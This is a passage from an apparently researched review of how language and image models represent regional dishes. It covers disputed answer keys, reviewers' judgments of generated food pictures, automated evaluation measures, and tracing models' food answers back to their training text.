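These tests all need an answer key, and for food the key is often one person's version or an incomplete list. Wikidata's entry for soy sauce chicken listed chicken but no soy sauce, so a model that included soy sauce would lose marks in the test by Zhou and colleagues. Wikidata's entry for frico, an Italian dish, lists cheese without specifying the type.

The researchers therefore hired three people familiar with each cuisine to judge Llama 3's answers, and told them to accept reasonable substitutes and traditional ingredients missing from Wikidata. In their judgments, Iran fell from first place to near the bottom with 52%, while Britain scored 72%, the United States 70%, China 69% and Russia 45%. Different people judged each cuisine, and some may have been more lenient than others. Even people judging the same cuisine agreed only moderately, with a kappa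 of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Using an AI model as the judge doesn't solve this. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o ranked the countries in generally the same order as the human judges did. But it scored the Russian answers at 31%, while the human judges scored them at 45%, the largest difference for any country. If the model lacks information about a cuisine, it may reject correct answers about it.

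Customs vary within countries too. Palta and Rudinger had two people from each of three countries check their questions. The two Indians agreed on only 76% of them, mainly because tipping differs across India. The Chinese reviewers noted that some practices applied in other regions but not in their own.

A dish's origin can be just as hard to settle. Zhou and colleagues left out dishes with more than one country of origin, which makes marking simpler but removes much of the food that neighbouring countries share. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* kept such dishes and listed every origin its researchers could find. For chak-chak, a fried-dough sweet, the list includes Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and the Tatar and Bashkir communities of Russia. A model earned partial credit for naming some of the countries and lost credit for adding wrong ones.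 More than a fifth of the dishes had several origins, so an answer key with one country per dish would have marked many correct answers wrong.

### Whether asking in the local language helps

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama 3 in English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew. It did best in English on every country's dishes, even Korean ones, which Korean cooks write about in Korean. The language of the sentence mattered more than the language of the dish's name. Llama 3 did worse on an English sentence with a foreign dish name than on one entirely in English, but still better than on a sentence entirely in another language.

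To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only dishes whose names and ingredients Wikidata records in all six languages. These dishes are likely to be known internationally and to have plenty of English text about them. The result could be the opposite for a village dish that people discuss only in Korean.

The post-Soviet study shows that the language of a question can also change the answer. Its researchers asked two 2024 models, Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, about the origins of 433 dishes in Russian and in Ukrainian. Both models named Russia and Ukraine too often. When a dish came from both countries, they more often named the country whose language the question was in. Asking in the local language can therefore make a model look knowledgeable about local food when its answer only reflects the language of the question.

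In a separate task, the models described what a dish looks like. An image generator drew each description without being told the dish's name, and a program compared the drawing with real photographs. Descriptions in Russian, which has more training text, produced closer matches than those in Ukrainian, even for Ukrainian dishes. Success at describing a dish was only weakly related to success at naming its origin.

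### Results for models from 2026

Most of these tests used models that are now old. A newer test comes from *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of language models specialised in Arabic. The models' developers wrote 1,597 five-option questions about Arab cooking, covering ingredients, cooking steps, quantities and timings, regional origins, health and diet, and religious rules. Native Arabic speakers checked that each question had one clear answer based on a particular recipe.

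*Jais 3* (2026) reports scores on an Arab cuisine test, presumably the same one. The number in most of the model names is roughly how many billions of parameters the model has.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% |
| Jais 3, 375B | 89.8% |
| Jais 3, 7B | 85.5% |
| Jais 3, 3.7B | 82.6% |
| Jais 2, 70B | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 76.6% |
| Jais 2, 8B | 71.6% |

A general model from OpenAI scored higher than any model specialised in Arabic. Among small models, the 7B version of Jais 3 beat the slightly larger Qwen3.5 by nine points, which suggests that specialised training can make up for size. It doesn't always do so, since the 8B version of Jais 2 scored lower than Qwen3.5 even though its makers had trained it on Arabic recipes. Models also improved quickly, and a 3.7B model from November 2026 outscored a 70B model from the previous generation.

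These scores are high, but the questions are multiple-choice, and one average for the whole Arab world could hide weak results for Mauritania or Yemen. The test also leaves out most of sub-Saharan Africa, the source of most of the dishes in World Wide Dishes that older models couldn't place.

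## Generated pictures of dishes, judged by people who know them

Researchers show generated pictures of dishes to people who grew up with the food because, unlike tests of recognition and knowledge, the pictures have no answer key, not even a disputed one. A program that doesn't recognise adalu can't check whether a picture of it is right.

### The World Wide Dishes review

After collecting dishes from volunteers, Magomere and colleagues recruited people through the same networks to judge how image models depict the dishes. They chose 30 dishes each from Algeria, Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. For comparison, they selected US dishes, going beyond their own collection to cover different regions and cultures. They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and an open model, Stable Diffusion 2.1.

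They used the same plain prompt throughout to imitate an ordinary user. It gave the food's local name and country, and asked for a photograph of it served and ready to eat. This gave the models more information than the bare word "banku", for which Rege and colleagues got a picture of a bank.

The 52 reviewers were ambassadors and some of the study's authors, and they judged dishes from their own part of the world. For each picture, they recorded on a form how well they knew the dish and whether the picture showed food. If it did, they also recorded whether it was the named dish, how closely it matched what they expected, and whether the plate, utensils and setting were right.

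The table shows how often they accepted the picture as the named dish. The last row is the plain average of the five African countries.

| Country | Reviewers | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 | 76.9% | 83.2% | 41.6% |
| South Africa | 6 | 31.9% | 54.1% | 16.4% |
| Kenya | 7 | 22.8% | 39.3% | 16.2% |
| Algeria | 13 | 5.1% | 28.8% | 9.5% |
| Nigeria | 4 | 18.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
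| Cameroon | 9 | 19.0% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| African average | | 19.4% | 30.5% | 9.9% |

The gap between the United States and the African average is 52.7 points for DALL-E 3, only slightly smaller than the 57.5 points for DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 improved on DALL-E 2 by 16 to 24 points for Kenya, South Africa and Algeria, but did slightly worse for Nigeria and Cameroon. Stable Diffusion has the smallest gap, 31.7 points, mainly because it also got most US dishes wrong.

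### What the percentages count

These are percentages of all reviews, including those in which the reviewer didn't see food. The paper doesn't say this, but it can be worked out from the figures. Kenya had 145 reviews of DALL-E 3 pictures, and the reviewer saw food in 118 of them. The published 39.3% matches 57 out of 145, while no whole number out of 118 gives 39.3%. The figures for Algeria, Nigeria and South Africa also fit only if the total is all reviews.

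The figures therefore count reviews, so a picture that three people judged counts three times. Magomere and colleagues imply that each model made about 150 pictures per country, or five per dish. If so, DALL-E 3's pictures averaged about one review each in Kenya, one and a half in Algeria and more than three in Cameroon. Pooling all 1,708 African reviews of DALL-E 3 instead of averaging the countries gives 29.4%, so the weighting makes little difference.

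Precision depends more on the number of dishes than on the number of reviews. If a model usually gets all five pictures of a dish right or all five wrong, each African figure is based on only 30 independent cases, and sampling error could shift it by six to nine points. The difference between Nigeria and Cameroon could then be due to chance, but the gap between either country and the United States is far too large for that.

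A harder problem is that no group of reviewers judged both American and African pictures, so the groups may have applied different standards. They clearly did for image quality. Cameroonian reviewers gave Stable Diffusion 99.1% for quality and American reviewers gave it 34.8%, although a model's pictures are unlikely to be that much sharper for one country. But the Cameroonian reviewers were more generous on quality, so general strictness is a poor explanation for the 14.6% they gave for accuracy.

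Reviewers also knew which dish they were judging and probably knew what the project was about, and some had helped design it. That could have made them quicker to find fault with pictures of African dishes. It matters less for judging whether a picture showed food at all, which leaves little room for interpretation. Reviewers said Stable Diffusion's pictures showed food in 90.4% of US reviews but only 42.2% of Algerian ones.

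### What the pictures showed instead

Most of DALL-E 3's failures were pictures of the wrong food. If you leave out the reviews in which the reviewer saw no food, the African average rises only from 30.5% to about 35%, and Cameroon's figure stays at 15%.

The wrong food was often a generic soup or stew with assorted vegetables that had nothing to do with the recipe. Nigerian and Kenyan reviewers noticed that DALL-E 2 tended to draw soups, stews and curries even for dishes that are nothing like them. Algerian reviewers mostly saw vegetables and vegetarian meals, though Algerians eat many other foods.

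Some pictures showed an ingredient instead of the dish. For *ila alasepo*, a Nigerian okra soup, the models drew raw okra. For *mashonza*, a South African stew of mopane worms (edible caterpillars), one picture showed worms in a bowl. These errors suggest a model linked the name to the ingredient but not to the cooking. More captioned photographs of the finished dish might help, but the study didn't test that.

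Reviewers also objected to the dishware and settings in the pictures. Dishes from Cameroon, Nigeria and South Africa often came in bowls with a generic "African" pattern that has no particular meaning in any of those countries. Kenyan dishes appeared on clay plates in rustic settings, and one picture showed adalu in a rusted bowl. Magomere and colleagues compare generated pictures with contributors' own photographs and argue that the rough clay makes Africa look frozen in time. They give selected examples and don't count the pictures with clay bowls, so the claim that the style was common rests on the reviewers' impressions.

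The Algerian pictures were a partial exception. Their patterns were in Amazigh and Moorish styles found across North Africa, not just in Algeria, but some pictures showed suitable pottery from Kabylia, a region of Algeria.

The pictures of US dishes also had a standard look, with nearly all showing the food on a finished wooden board, table or counter. None of the American reviewers called this a stereotype, and the researchers treat it as neutral. Putting different dishes in one setting still flattens them, but it doesn't demean anyone. A measure that only checked whether pictures of a country's food looked alike would penalise the wooden boards and the clay bowls equally.

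The clay bowls in DALL-E 3's pictures could come partly from the automatic rewriting of its prompts, which Urman and colleagues found to be a source of stereotypes. But all three models produced clay bowls, so rewriting can't be the whole explanation.

Reviewers could also mark a picture as disturbing, and they decided for themselves what that meant. Averaged over the three models, they marked 31.5% of Nigerian pictures, 10.5% of Cameroonian ones, 8.1% of Kenyan ones and 3.1% of American ones. The Nigerian figure comes from only four reviewers. Kenya's average is high largely because of Stable Diffusion, whose rate was 18.1%. DALL-E 3's rate for Kenyan pictures was 2.1%, close to its 1.0% for American ones.

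Reviewers who called a picture disturbing probably didn't always find it disgusting. The researchers searched the written comments for words such as "rotten", "burnt" and "vomit". For DALL-E 3's Nigerian pictures, they found such words in 0.6% of cases, although reviewers had called 36.4% disturbing. Misrepresentations of their food may have disturbed some reviewers, and others may have disliked how a picture looked without using any of the listed words.

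### Food in two later studies

The models in the review are now several generations old: DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 date from 2022, and DALL-E 3 from 2023. In two studies from 2025, people rated later models' pictures of dishes, buildings, clothes and other subjects.

Rege and colleagues hired three people per country through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. They rated each picture from 1 to 5 on how likely they would be to find the item in their country and on how closely the picture resembled real photographs. The pictures came from FLUX.1 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fifty of the 300 items were foods.

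In the examples the researchers chose to illustrate their method, the more famous dish usually scored higher, but the scores did not divide neatly between Western and non-Western dishes. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 3.5's picture of omurice, a Japanese omelette with rice, scored 0.83 for how likely people were to find it in their country. Its picture of chicken biryani scored 0.31, though biryani is one of the best-known dishes in India. FLUX's pictures scored 0.93 for spaghetti and meatballs and 0.46 for saimin, a noodle soup from Hawaii.

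The training captions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are public, so the researchers could count how often each item's name occurs in them. For the 50 foods, that count had a rank correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of whether the picture showed the right dish. This was the highest correlation of the six subjects, with fashion at 0.34 and art at 0.04. The newer models' training data is unpublished, so the researchers used the same counts as a stand-in. The food correlation was then 0.55 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.38 for FLUX.

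This is better evidence than the World Wide Dishes review that rarity in the training data leads to bad pictures, because the review didn't measure training data. It is still a correlation across 50 dishes. Dishes that people write about often may also be simpler to draw, and counting exact names misses other spellings.

All 50 foods also had entries and several photographs on Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia. The set therefore leaves out dishes without that coverage, such as many in World Wide Dishes, which may be why the regional gaps were so much smaller. When asked whether they could find the item in their country, people gave FLUX's pictures an average of 2.83 for African items, 2.77 for European ones and 3.29 for North American ones. These averages combine food with the other five subjects, but they show an advantage for North America and none for Europe.

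Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, report food separately. They listed 50 foods from each of ten countries, and three people per country compared a generated picture of each food with three real photographs. The generated pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX. The table ranks each country by overall likeness, where 1 is best.

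| Country | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mexico | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Spain | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Azerbaijan | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| China | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| South Korea | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Ethiopia | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The researchers conclude that models fail especially on under-represented countries, including Ethiopia and Azerbaijan. The food results fit that conclusion for Ethiopia, but Azerbaijan ranked above China and South Korea with every model, and the researchers class both of those countries as over-represented. They based that label on the Asia Power Index, which ranks countries by influence, rather than on a count of pictures or captions. Pakistan came second or third with every model, though few people would expect it to have more food photographs online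 than China.

Strict reviewers could explain China's position, since China also came last for clothing and architecture with Stable Diffusion XL. They are less likely to explain South Korea's, because the same three Koreans put their country in the top three for both clothing and architecture with every model. South Korea's weakness therefore seems specific to food.

Rankings also don't show how large the differences are, so the country in tenth place may be only slightly behind the one in fifth. Each reviewer saw only about 17 foods from each model, because the survey picked one of the three models at random for each question. A program collected the real photographs from Bing, and for a dish with few pictures online, some of them may have shown something else. A correct generated image would then have scored badly.

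On presentation and plating, the United States ranked first and Spain second for all three models, while Ethiopia ranked ninth for one model and last for the other two. This fits the earlier complaints about how models present African food, though Ethiopia was the only African country in the study.

### Whether software can replace the reviewers

Reviewing pictures by hand is slow. The World Wide Dishes review took 6,672 judgments to cover six countries and three models, so Magomere and colleagues tried two automated measures on pictures of dishes from every continent.

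In the first, they showed each picture to LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, and asked it about details such as the setting, utensils and lighting. One question was what the dish or plate was made of, with ceramic, glass, metal, plastic, wood, paper and clay as the options. LLaVA answered ceramic most often for each of the three image models, although the reviewers had complained of too many clay bowls.

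Part of this disagreement comes from the answer options. Fired clay is a ceramic, so an earthenware bowl could be labelled either clay or ceramic. The reviewers had objected to bowls that looked rough, rusted or old-fashioned, and no option covered that. The researchers also present the ceramic plates as a stereotype, but people in much of the world eat from ceramic plates. We can't identify a stereotype by counting materials without knowing how often people use each one for that dish.

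For the second measure, they used CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. They drew up a list of words for how food looks, with positive ones such as "fancy" and "high-end" and negative ones such as "cheap", "greasy" and "weird". GPT-4o suggested additions, and community ambassadors helped to edit the list. The program then compared every picture with phrases such as "A photo of greasy food". If **v** is the list for the picture and **t** the list for the phrase, their similarity is

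**v** · **t** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**t**‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Let *P* be a picture's average similarity to the positive phrases, *N* its average similarity to the negative ones, and *D* = *P* − *N*. The final score stretches these differences to run from −1 to 1:

score = 2 (*D* − *D*min) / (*D*max − *D*min) − 1.

Because of the stretching, a score of zero is the midpoint between the two most extreme pictures. If *D* runs from −0.03 to 0.07 across all the pictures, a picture with *D* = 0.01 gets a score of 2 × 0.04 / 0.10 − 1, or −0.2, even though it is closer to the positive phrases than to the negative ones. The scores can rank continents, but a score below zero doesn't mean that a picture looks more like "cheap food" than "fancy food".

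The published equations also appear to contain a mistake. They multiply the similarities to negative phrases by −1 and then subtract their average, so the score becomes *P* + *N* instead of *P* − *N*. If the program did the same, resembling greasy food would raise a picture's score. The text describes a difference between the two averages, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

The measure linked both Africa and North America to negative words. Most of the North American dishes in the collection are from the US, and the reviewers had found the US pictures mostly accurate and seldom disturbing. An accurate picture of a burger may well look cheap and greasy, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the African pictures were bad. In their discussion, the researchers mention the negative association for Africa but not the one for North America.

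To validate the measure, the researchers looked at the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring DALL-E 2 pictures and found that the scores agreed with the community's opinions. The high-scoring pictures had attractive backgrounds or careful arrangements, and the low-scoring ones had dark or dull ones. This suggests that the measure responds to photographic style, so it is little help in detecting a wrong dish in a well-lit picture.

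Rege and colleagues tested a wider range of measures against people's ratings, again across all six subjects. Comparing generated pictures with real photographs worked best, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 with people's ratings of likeness. An earlier method scores how well a picture matches a sentence saying that it is culturally relevant to a country. Those scores had correlations of −0.04 to 0.13 with people's judgments, so they were almost useless as a substitute for them.

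Automatic scores for pictures of food can differ widely from people's judgments. For *jalangkote*, an Indonesian filled pastry, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a stone building. The cultural-relevance method gave the building 0.112, nearly twice the 0.060 it gave a picture of bangles that people had rated 5 out of 5. The building may have looked Indonesian, and the method doesn't check whether the picture shows a pastry. Even the comparison with real photographs can miss large differences. Two versions of it scored omurice only slightly higher than biryani (0.67 to 0.62 and 0.79 to 0.71), while people's ratings of the two were far apart.

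The researchers also gave their survey questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can describe pictures. When it had real photographs for comparison, its ratings of likeness correlated with people's at about 0.4, no better than simpler methods. It caught obvious failures, such as a cartoon animal in place of *kiping*, a Philippine rice wafer, but was less reliable on details. Nigerian raters approved of a picture of jollof rice and praised its colour and ingredients, but Gemini's response was that the grains looked like orzo pasta and that cooks don't garnish jollof with a large green sprig. The researchers count this as Gemini's error, but its assessment may also have been stricter than that of people who were content with a good likeness.

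People's ratings are noisy too, which limits how well any measure can match them. A model asked for *pabellón criollo*, a Venezuelan dish of rice, beans and beef, drew a pavilion. Two Venezuelan raters saw that it wasn't the dish, but one gave it 1 out of 5 and the other gave it 5, explaining that the prompt should have mentioned food. Two Indonesians criticised the same unrealistic topping in a picture of a pineapple tart, but they also gave the picture 1 and 5. With only three raters per picture, one such rating can move the average by more than a point.

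Another approach is to train a measure on people's ratings. Bayramli and colleagues trained a model to place pictures close together if reviewers thought them alike and far apart if not. It learns by reducing

(1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ* [*yᵢ dᵢ*² + (1 − *yᵢ*) max(0, *m* − *dᵢ*)²],

where *N* is the number of pairs of pictures, *dᵢ* is the distance between the two pictures in a pair, *yᵢ* is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and *m* is the minimum distance that mismatched pictures should keep. The weight *wᵢ* is the reviewers' rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A generated picture with a very low rating therefore counts as a mismatch but has very little weight, so the measure learns least from the pictures that people thought worst.

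### Repeated editing

Users who get a wrong picture can ask the model to correct it. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues tested whether that helps, using five families of open models and six countries. Food, one of eight subjects, included main dishes, staples, snacks, desserts and drinks. The researchers asked each model five times in a row to change a picture to represent, for example, a traditional dessert in Kenya. People from the country concerned then rated the original and the versions after one, three and five edits.

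Their ratings fell sharply as the edits accumulated, while CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly. But the human score averages cultural accuracy with image quality, so some of the fall may reflect damage to image quality from repeated editing. Seo and colleagues don't break the scores down by subject, so the size of the fall for food is unknown.

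They built their own measure, which retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject, turns it into yes/no questions and has a vision-language model answer them from the picture. It picked the same best version as people 73.8% of the time and the same worst version 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four. But people tended to prefer the unedited picture, so a rule that always picked the original as best and the fifth edit as worst might also score well. For food, the measure is limited by the quality of Wikipedia's account of the dish, and there may not be one.

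In another test, the researchers started with a plain green mannequin and added a background, local text, food, clothing and accessories in turn. Qwen-Image-Edit followed the instructions for food and clothing more closely than FLUX.1 Kontext, which made better-looking pictures. A user who chose between them by appearance alone could pick the one that was worse at adding the right food.

When prompts named no country, the pictures most resembled those for the United States. Pictures for China and Korea closely resembled each other, as did those for Kenya and Nigeria. These comparisons again combine all eight subjects. They also rely on CLIP, which may be poor at telling Kenyan scenes from Nigerian ones.

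### Newer image models

Image generators continue to improve on general tests. *LLaDA-Image*, a September 2026 paper, reports an overall score of 64.7 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 on a broad test of image generation, compared with 54.1 for GPT-Image 1. The paper doesn't break these scores down by dish or country.

Newer image models may make pictures that people like better without a similar gain in cultural accuracy. Rege and colleagues calculate that on a site where users choose which of two pictures they like better, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when they asked people whether they could find the pictured item in their country, the newer model averaged 2.99 out of 5 and the older one 2.72. The prompts also differed, since the site's pictures come from detailed prompts and the study gave the models only an item's name.

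For richer countries, the average stereotype rating on a five-point scale rose from 1.65 for the oldest model to 1.86 for FLUX, while for developing countries it fell from 2.02 to 1.82. The researchers' finding that better models rely more on stereotypes therefore fits their ratings only for richer countries. Both changes are small, and the averages combine food with the other subjects.

*CulturalFrames* (2025) had people rate images from more recent commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Imagen 3, for stereotypes as well as accuracy and quality. The three raters for each country had to be citizens who were born there, spent most of their childhood there and still lived there. This is stricter than requiring only nationality, which can include people who left as infants.

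*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example of the details such raters notice. The prompt asked for friends sharing feijoada, a black bean stew, in a Brazilian home. An annotator rejected one picture because the stew was a brownish liquid with green grains like peas, and because the room didn't look typically Brazilian. The paper's scoring model, trained to predict such preferences, also gave that picture a lower score (0.87) than the one the annotator preferred (1.38).

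## Tracing food answers back to the training text

Unlike Stable Diffusion 1.5, most models learned from data that their makers haven't published, so outsiders can't check whether a wrong answer about banku comes from missing text, misleading text or something else. To trace an answer, researchers need a model whose makers have released its training text and a way to search that text.

OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, meets both conditions. The first OLMo models were trained on an open collection of three trillion tokens, or word fragments, described in *Dolma* (2024). Common Crawl web pages make up 85.3% of the collection, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). The institute also releases copies of its models saved at different points in training. Chan and colleagues tested 26 of these copies for each of four OLMo-2 models to track how the models'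 strategy for comparing countries changed during training.

One way to trace an answer is to search the training data for its exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of tokens, and *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it on OLMo-2's answers to moral questions in six languages. Exact matching works less well for food, because an answer such as "fried rice" is short and occurs in a huge number of documents. To explain why a model gave that answer for Indonesia, researchers have to know which countries those documents connect with fried rice.

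*LMEnt* (2025) points out that searching for exact words also misses text that says the same thing in different words. A search for "banku" or "Ghana" would miss a page about "sour corn dough from Accra."

### How MEMOED links a dish to a culture

The most detailed tracing of food answers is Li, Goel and colleagues' *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024). They developed a method called MEMOED ("memorization from pretraining document") and applied it to OLMo-7B and Dolma.

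The researchers first had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they ran the prompt 100 times with each of three subjects: "he", "she" and "my neighbor". The model picks each word partly at random, so the 33,000 results varied. Another language model, Llama 3, then extracted 2,370 different foods from the completions.

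The next step was to find documents that connect a food with a culture. A page that mentions both isn't enough, since a list of the world's restaurants might mention fifty countries. For each document, Li and colleagues therefore calculated

log₂(mentions of the culture / mentions of all other cultures),

counting both the country's name and its adjective, such as "China" and "Chinese". The result is 0 when the culture has as many mentions as all the others combined, and −1 when it has half as many. A document qualifies in either of two cases:

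- The result is 0 or higher, and the food and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once.
- The result is between −1 and 0, and they appear within two sentences of each other.

Take an invented web page about jollof rice that mentions Nigeria six times, Ghana four times and Britain once.

| Culture | Calculation | Does the page qualify? |
|---|---|---|
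| Nigeria | log₂(6/5) = 0.26 | Yes, if "jollof" is within 2,048 tokens |
| Ghana | log₂(4/7) = −0.81 | Only if "jollof" is within two sentences |
| Britain | log₂(1/10) = −3.32 | No |

The contribution score is the number of qualifying documents divided by the number of documents that mention the food at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that jollof rice appears in 5,000 documents and the model named it for ten cultures. If 1,500 documents qualify for Nigeria, 400 for Ghana and 10 for each of the other eight cultures, the scores are 0.30 for Nigeria, 0.08 for Ghana and 0.002 for each of the others.

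The last step is to check whether any culture stands out. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average. The average is 0.040 and the standard deviation is 0.090, so Nigeria's z-score is (0.30 − 0.040) / 0.090, or 2.9. Li and colleagues call a food memorised for a culture when the z-score is at least 2.6, so jollof rice would be memorised for Nigeria. Ghana's z-score is about 0.4, although 400 documents connect Ghana with the dish.

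This rule makes it hard for shared dishes to qualify. If two cultures have equally strong links to a dish and all the others have equally weak ones, neither can reach a z-score of 2.6 unless the model named the dish for at least 16 cultures. A dish strongly linked to only one culture can also fail, because the highest possible z-score among *n* cultures is √(*n* − 1). That is 2.24 for six cultures and 2.45 for seven, so a dish that the model named for six or seven cultures can never qualify. For dishes named for five or fewer, the researchers instead chose the culture with the highest contribution score, provided that the score was above 1/110.

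A measure that judges each pair separately would avoid the problem with shared dishes. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses one for image captions, called pointwise mutual information:

log(*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))).

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of captions that contain both words, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are the shares that contain each word. The result is above zero when the words occur together more often than they would by chance. By this measure, jollof could have a strong link to Ghana no matter how strong its link to Nigeria was.

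Word matching can cause its own errors. For example, Turkey is one of the 110 cultures, and a search that ignores capitalization would count every roast turkey recipe as a mention of the country.

### Generic answers crowd out specific ones

Li and colleagues sorted the foods into four main types. They classed a food as generic if the model named it for at least half the cultures.

| Type of answer | Example | Share of distinct foods | Share of responses |
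|---|---|---|---|
| Generic food | Chicken, rice | 4.1% | 79.2% |
| Food memorised for that culture | Miso soup for Japan | 46% | 4.12% |
| Food memorised for another culture | Biryani for Pakistan | Included in the row above | About 11% |
| Vaguer version of a known food | "Grilled chicken" for Indonesia's ayam goreng | About 38% | About 5% |

Nearly 80% of OLMo-7B's responses were drawn from 98 generic foods, while 1,098 memorised foods made up about 4%. The model could therefore produce many specific dishes but seldom did. This is a form of flattening, and a test that only checked whether the model had ever named a Ghanaian dish would not detect it.

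A generic answer such as chicken and rice may well be accurate for a Ghanaian neighbour's dinner, and a common food is a safe answer when the prompt is about what someone probably likes. A prompt for a typical Ghanaian dish might have produced more specific answers.

The researchers suspected that the model names generic foods so often because they are common in the training text. Generic foods with more mentions in that text did tend to appear in answers for more cultures, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The comparison includes only foods that the model named for at least 55 cultures, so it can't show what makes a food generic. A second calculation in the paper, based on the number of documents instead of mentions, gives a correlation of 0.36.

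### More documents, more memorised dishes

Cultures that appeared in more documents tended to have more memorised foods, with a rank correlation of 0.670. Cultures had about 11 memorised foods on average, but 13 of the 110 had none.

The result holds up under several changes. Lowering the z-score threshold to 2 gave a correlation of 0.688. Changing how randomly the model picked its words left more than 90% of the foods the same. The researchers also repeated the test on a later version of OLMo-7B and found a correlation of 0.829. But they used only ten cultures, chosen from those with the most and the fewest distinct answers, and comparing extremes tends to raise a correlation.

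Some of the correlation is built into the method. A food counts as memorised for a culture only if enough documents connect the two, and a culture that appears in few documents can have only a few such connections. If the model correctly named a Zambian dish that appears in Dolma mostly on pages about southern Africa, MEMOED wouldn't count the dish as memorised for Zambia, even if the model had learned it from those pages. MEMOED doesn't examine the model's internals, so "memorised" means only that the model gave an answer and the text contains a distinctive link that could explain it.

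Li and colleagues also asked people whether foods and items of clothing were typical of their own culture. The 257 participants came from eight countries, including Ghana, India and Mexico, and were living in the United States. Their judgments matched the memorised label moderately well for food, with an F1 score of 0.67, and better for clothing, with 0.85. F1 combines the share of typical items that the method found with the share of its picks that were typical, and 1 is a perfect match. Some disagreement is expected, because people in a country can eat a food often without considering it typical of their culture.

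### Dishes that spill over into other cultures' answers

The more food-related documents a culture had, the more often the model named that culture's memorised foods when asked about other cultures (a correlation of 0.716). Answers about cultures with fewer such documents were more likely to use another culture's foods (a correlation of −0.521).

Some of these answers are correct, even though they look like well-known cuisines displacing less-known ones. The model named biryani for Pakistan more often than for any other country except India, and Pakistanis do eat biryani. MEMOED counted it as an Indian dish because the text links it more strongly to India. Similarly, the model often named churrasco, Brazilian grilled meat, for Chile, where people also grill meat and use the same word. The 11% figure therefore includes both real mistakes and dishes that neighbouring countries share, and the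 paper doesn't separate them.

To find out why a model carries a dish over from one country to another, the researchers looked for common topics in documents that mentioned the dish and both countries. For biryani, the main topics were recipes and restaurants. This fits the idea that dishes carry over between countries that people write about together, but the researchers studied only two foods and two items of clothing this way.

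### The exceptions

The five cultures with the largest share of memorised food answers were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria, none of them Western. The bottom five were Qatar, South Africa, Tajikistan, Trinidad and Yemen. Memorised foods made up 42.2% of answers for Mexico and almost 30% for India, but only 11.5% for China, one of the most frequently mentioned countries in the data.

Nigeria ranks near the top, even though models usually got Nigerian dishes wrong in the image tests. Naming jollof rice is much easier than drawing *ila alasepo*, and the model could do well on the neighbour question with a few famous dishes, while Magomere and colleagues asked about 30 Nigerian dishes, many of them local. Nigerians also write a great deal in English, which may give an English-language model more to learn from. Cameroon, whose dishes also came out badly in the image tests, isn't among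 the 110 cultures.

The United States is another kind of exception, although the published figures are for clothing. It is one of the cultures mentioned most often in Dolma, but only 3% of the clothing answers about Americans were memorised and nearly 96% were generic. This is partly because an item the model names for many cultures is counted as generic rather than as belonging to any one of them. Jeans were counted this way even though they are an American invention. American foods that have spread around the world would be counted as generic for the same reason.

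Another possible reason is that people seldom write down what their readers already assume. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) calls this reporting bias and gives the example that people are less likely to write "yellow banana" than "green banana". An American who posts a meatloaf recipe for other Americans has little reason to mention the country, so MEMOED would find no link between the dish and the United States. Nobody has tested this explanation on the MEMOED results. If it is right, counting mentions of a country underestimates how much text describes its food when local writers rarely name the country.

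A correlation across cultures also can't show that adding documents would produce more specific answers. Countries that appear in many documents often have more restaurants abroad and more dish names that English speakers know, and either could help a model. Researchers would have to change the training text and retrain the model to separate these causes. OLMo-7B is a small English-language model from early 2024, and current chatbots may fall back on chicken and rice less often.

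### When a dish appears with the wrong country

The connections in the text may matter more than the amount of text. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* compared Llama 3.1's and Qwen2's answers about the origins of dishes with mC4, a public collection of multilingual web text. mC4 is a stand-in for the models' training data, which their makers haven't published.

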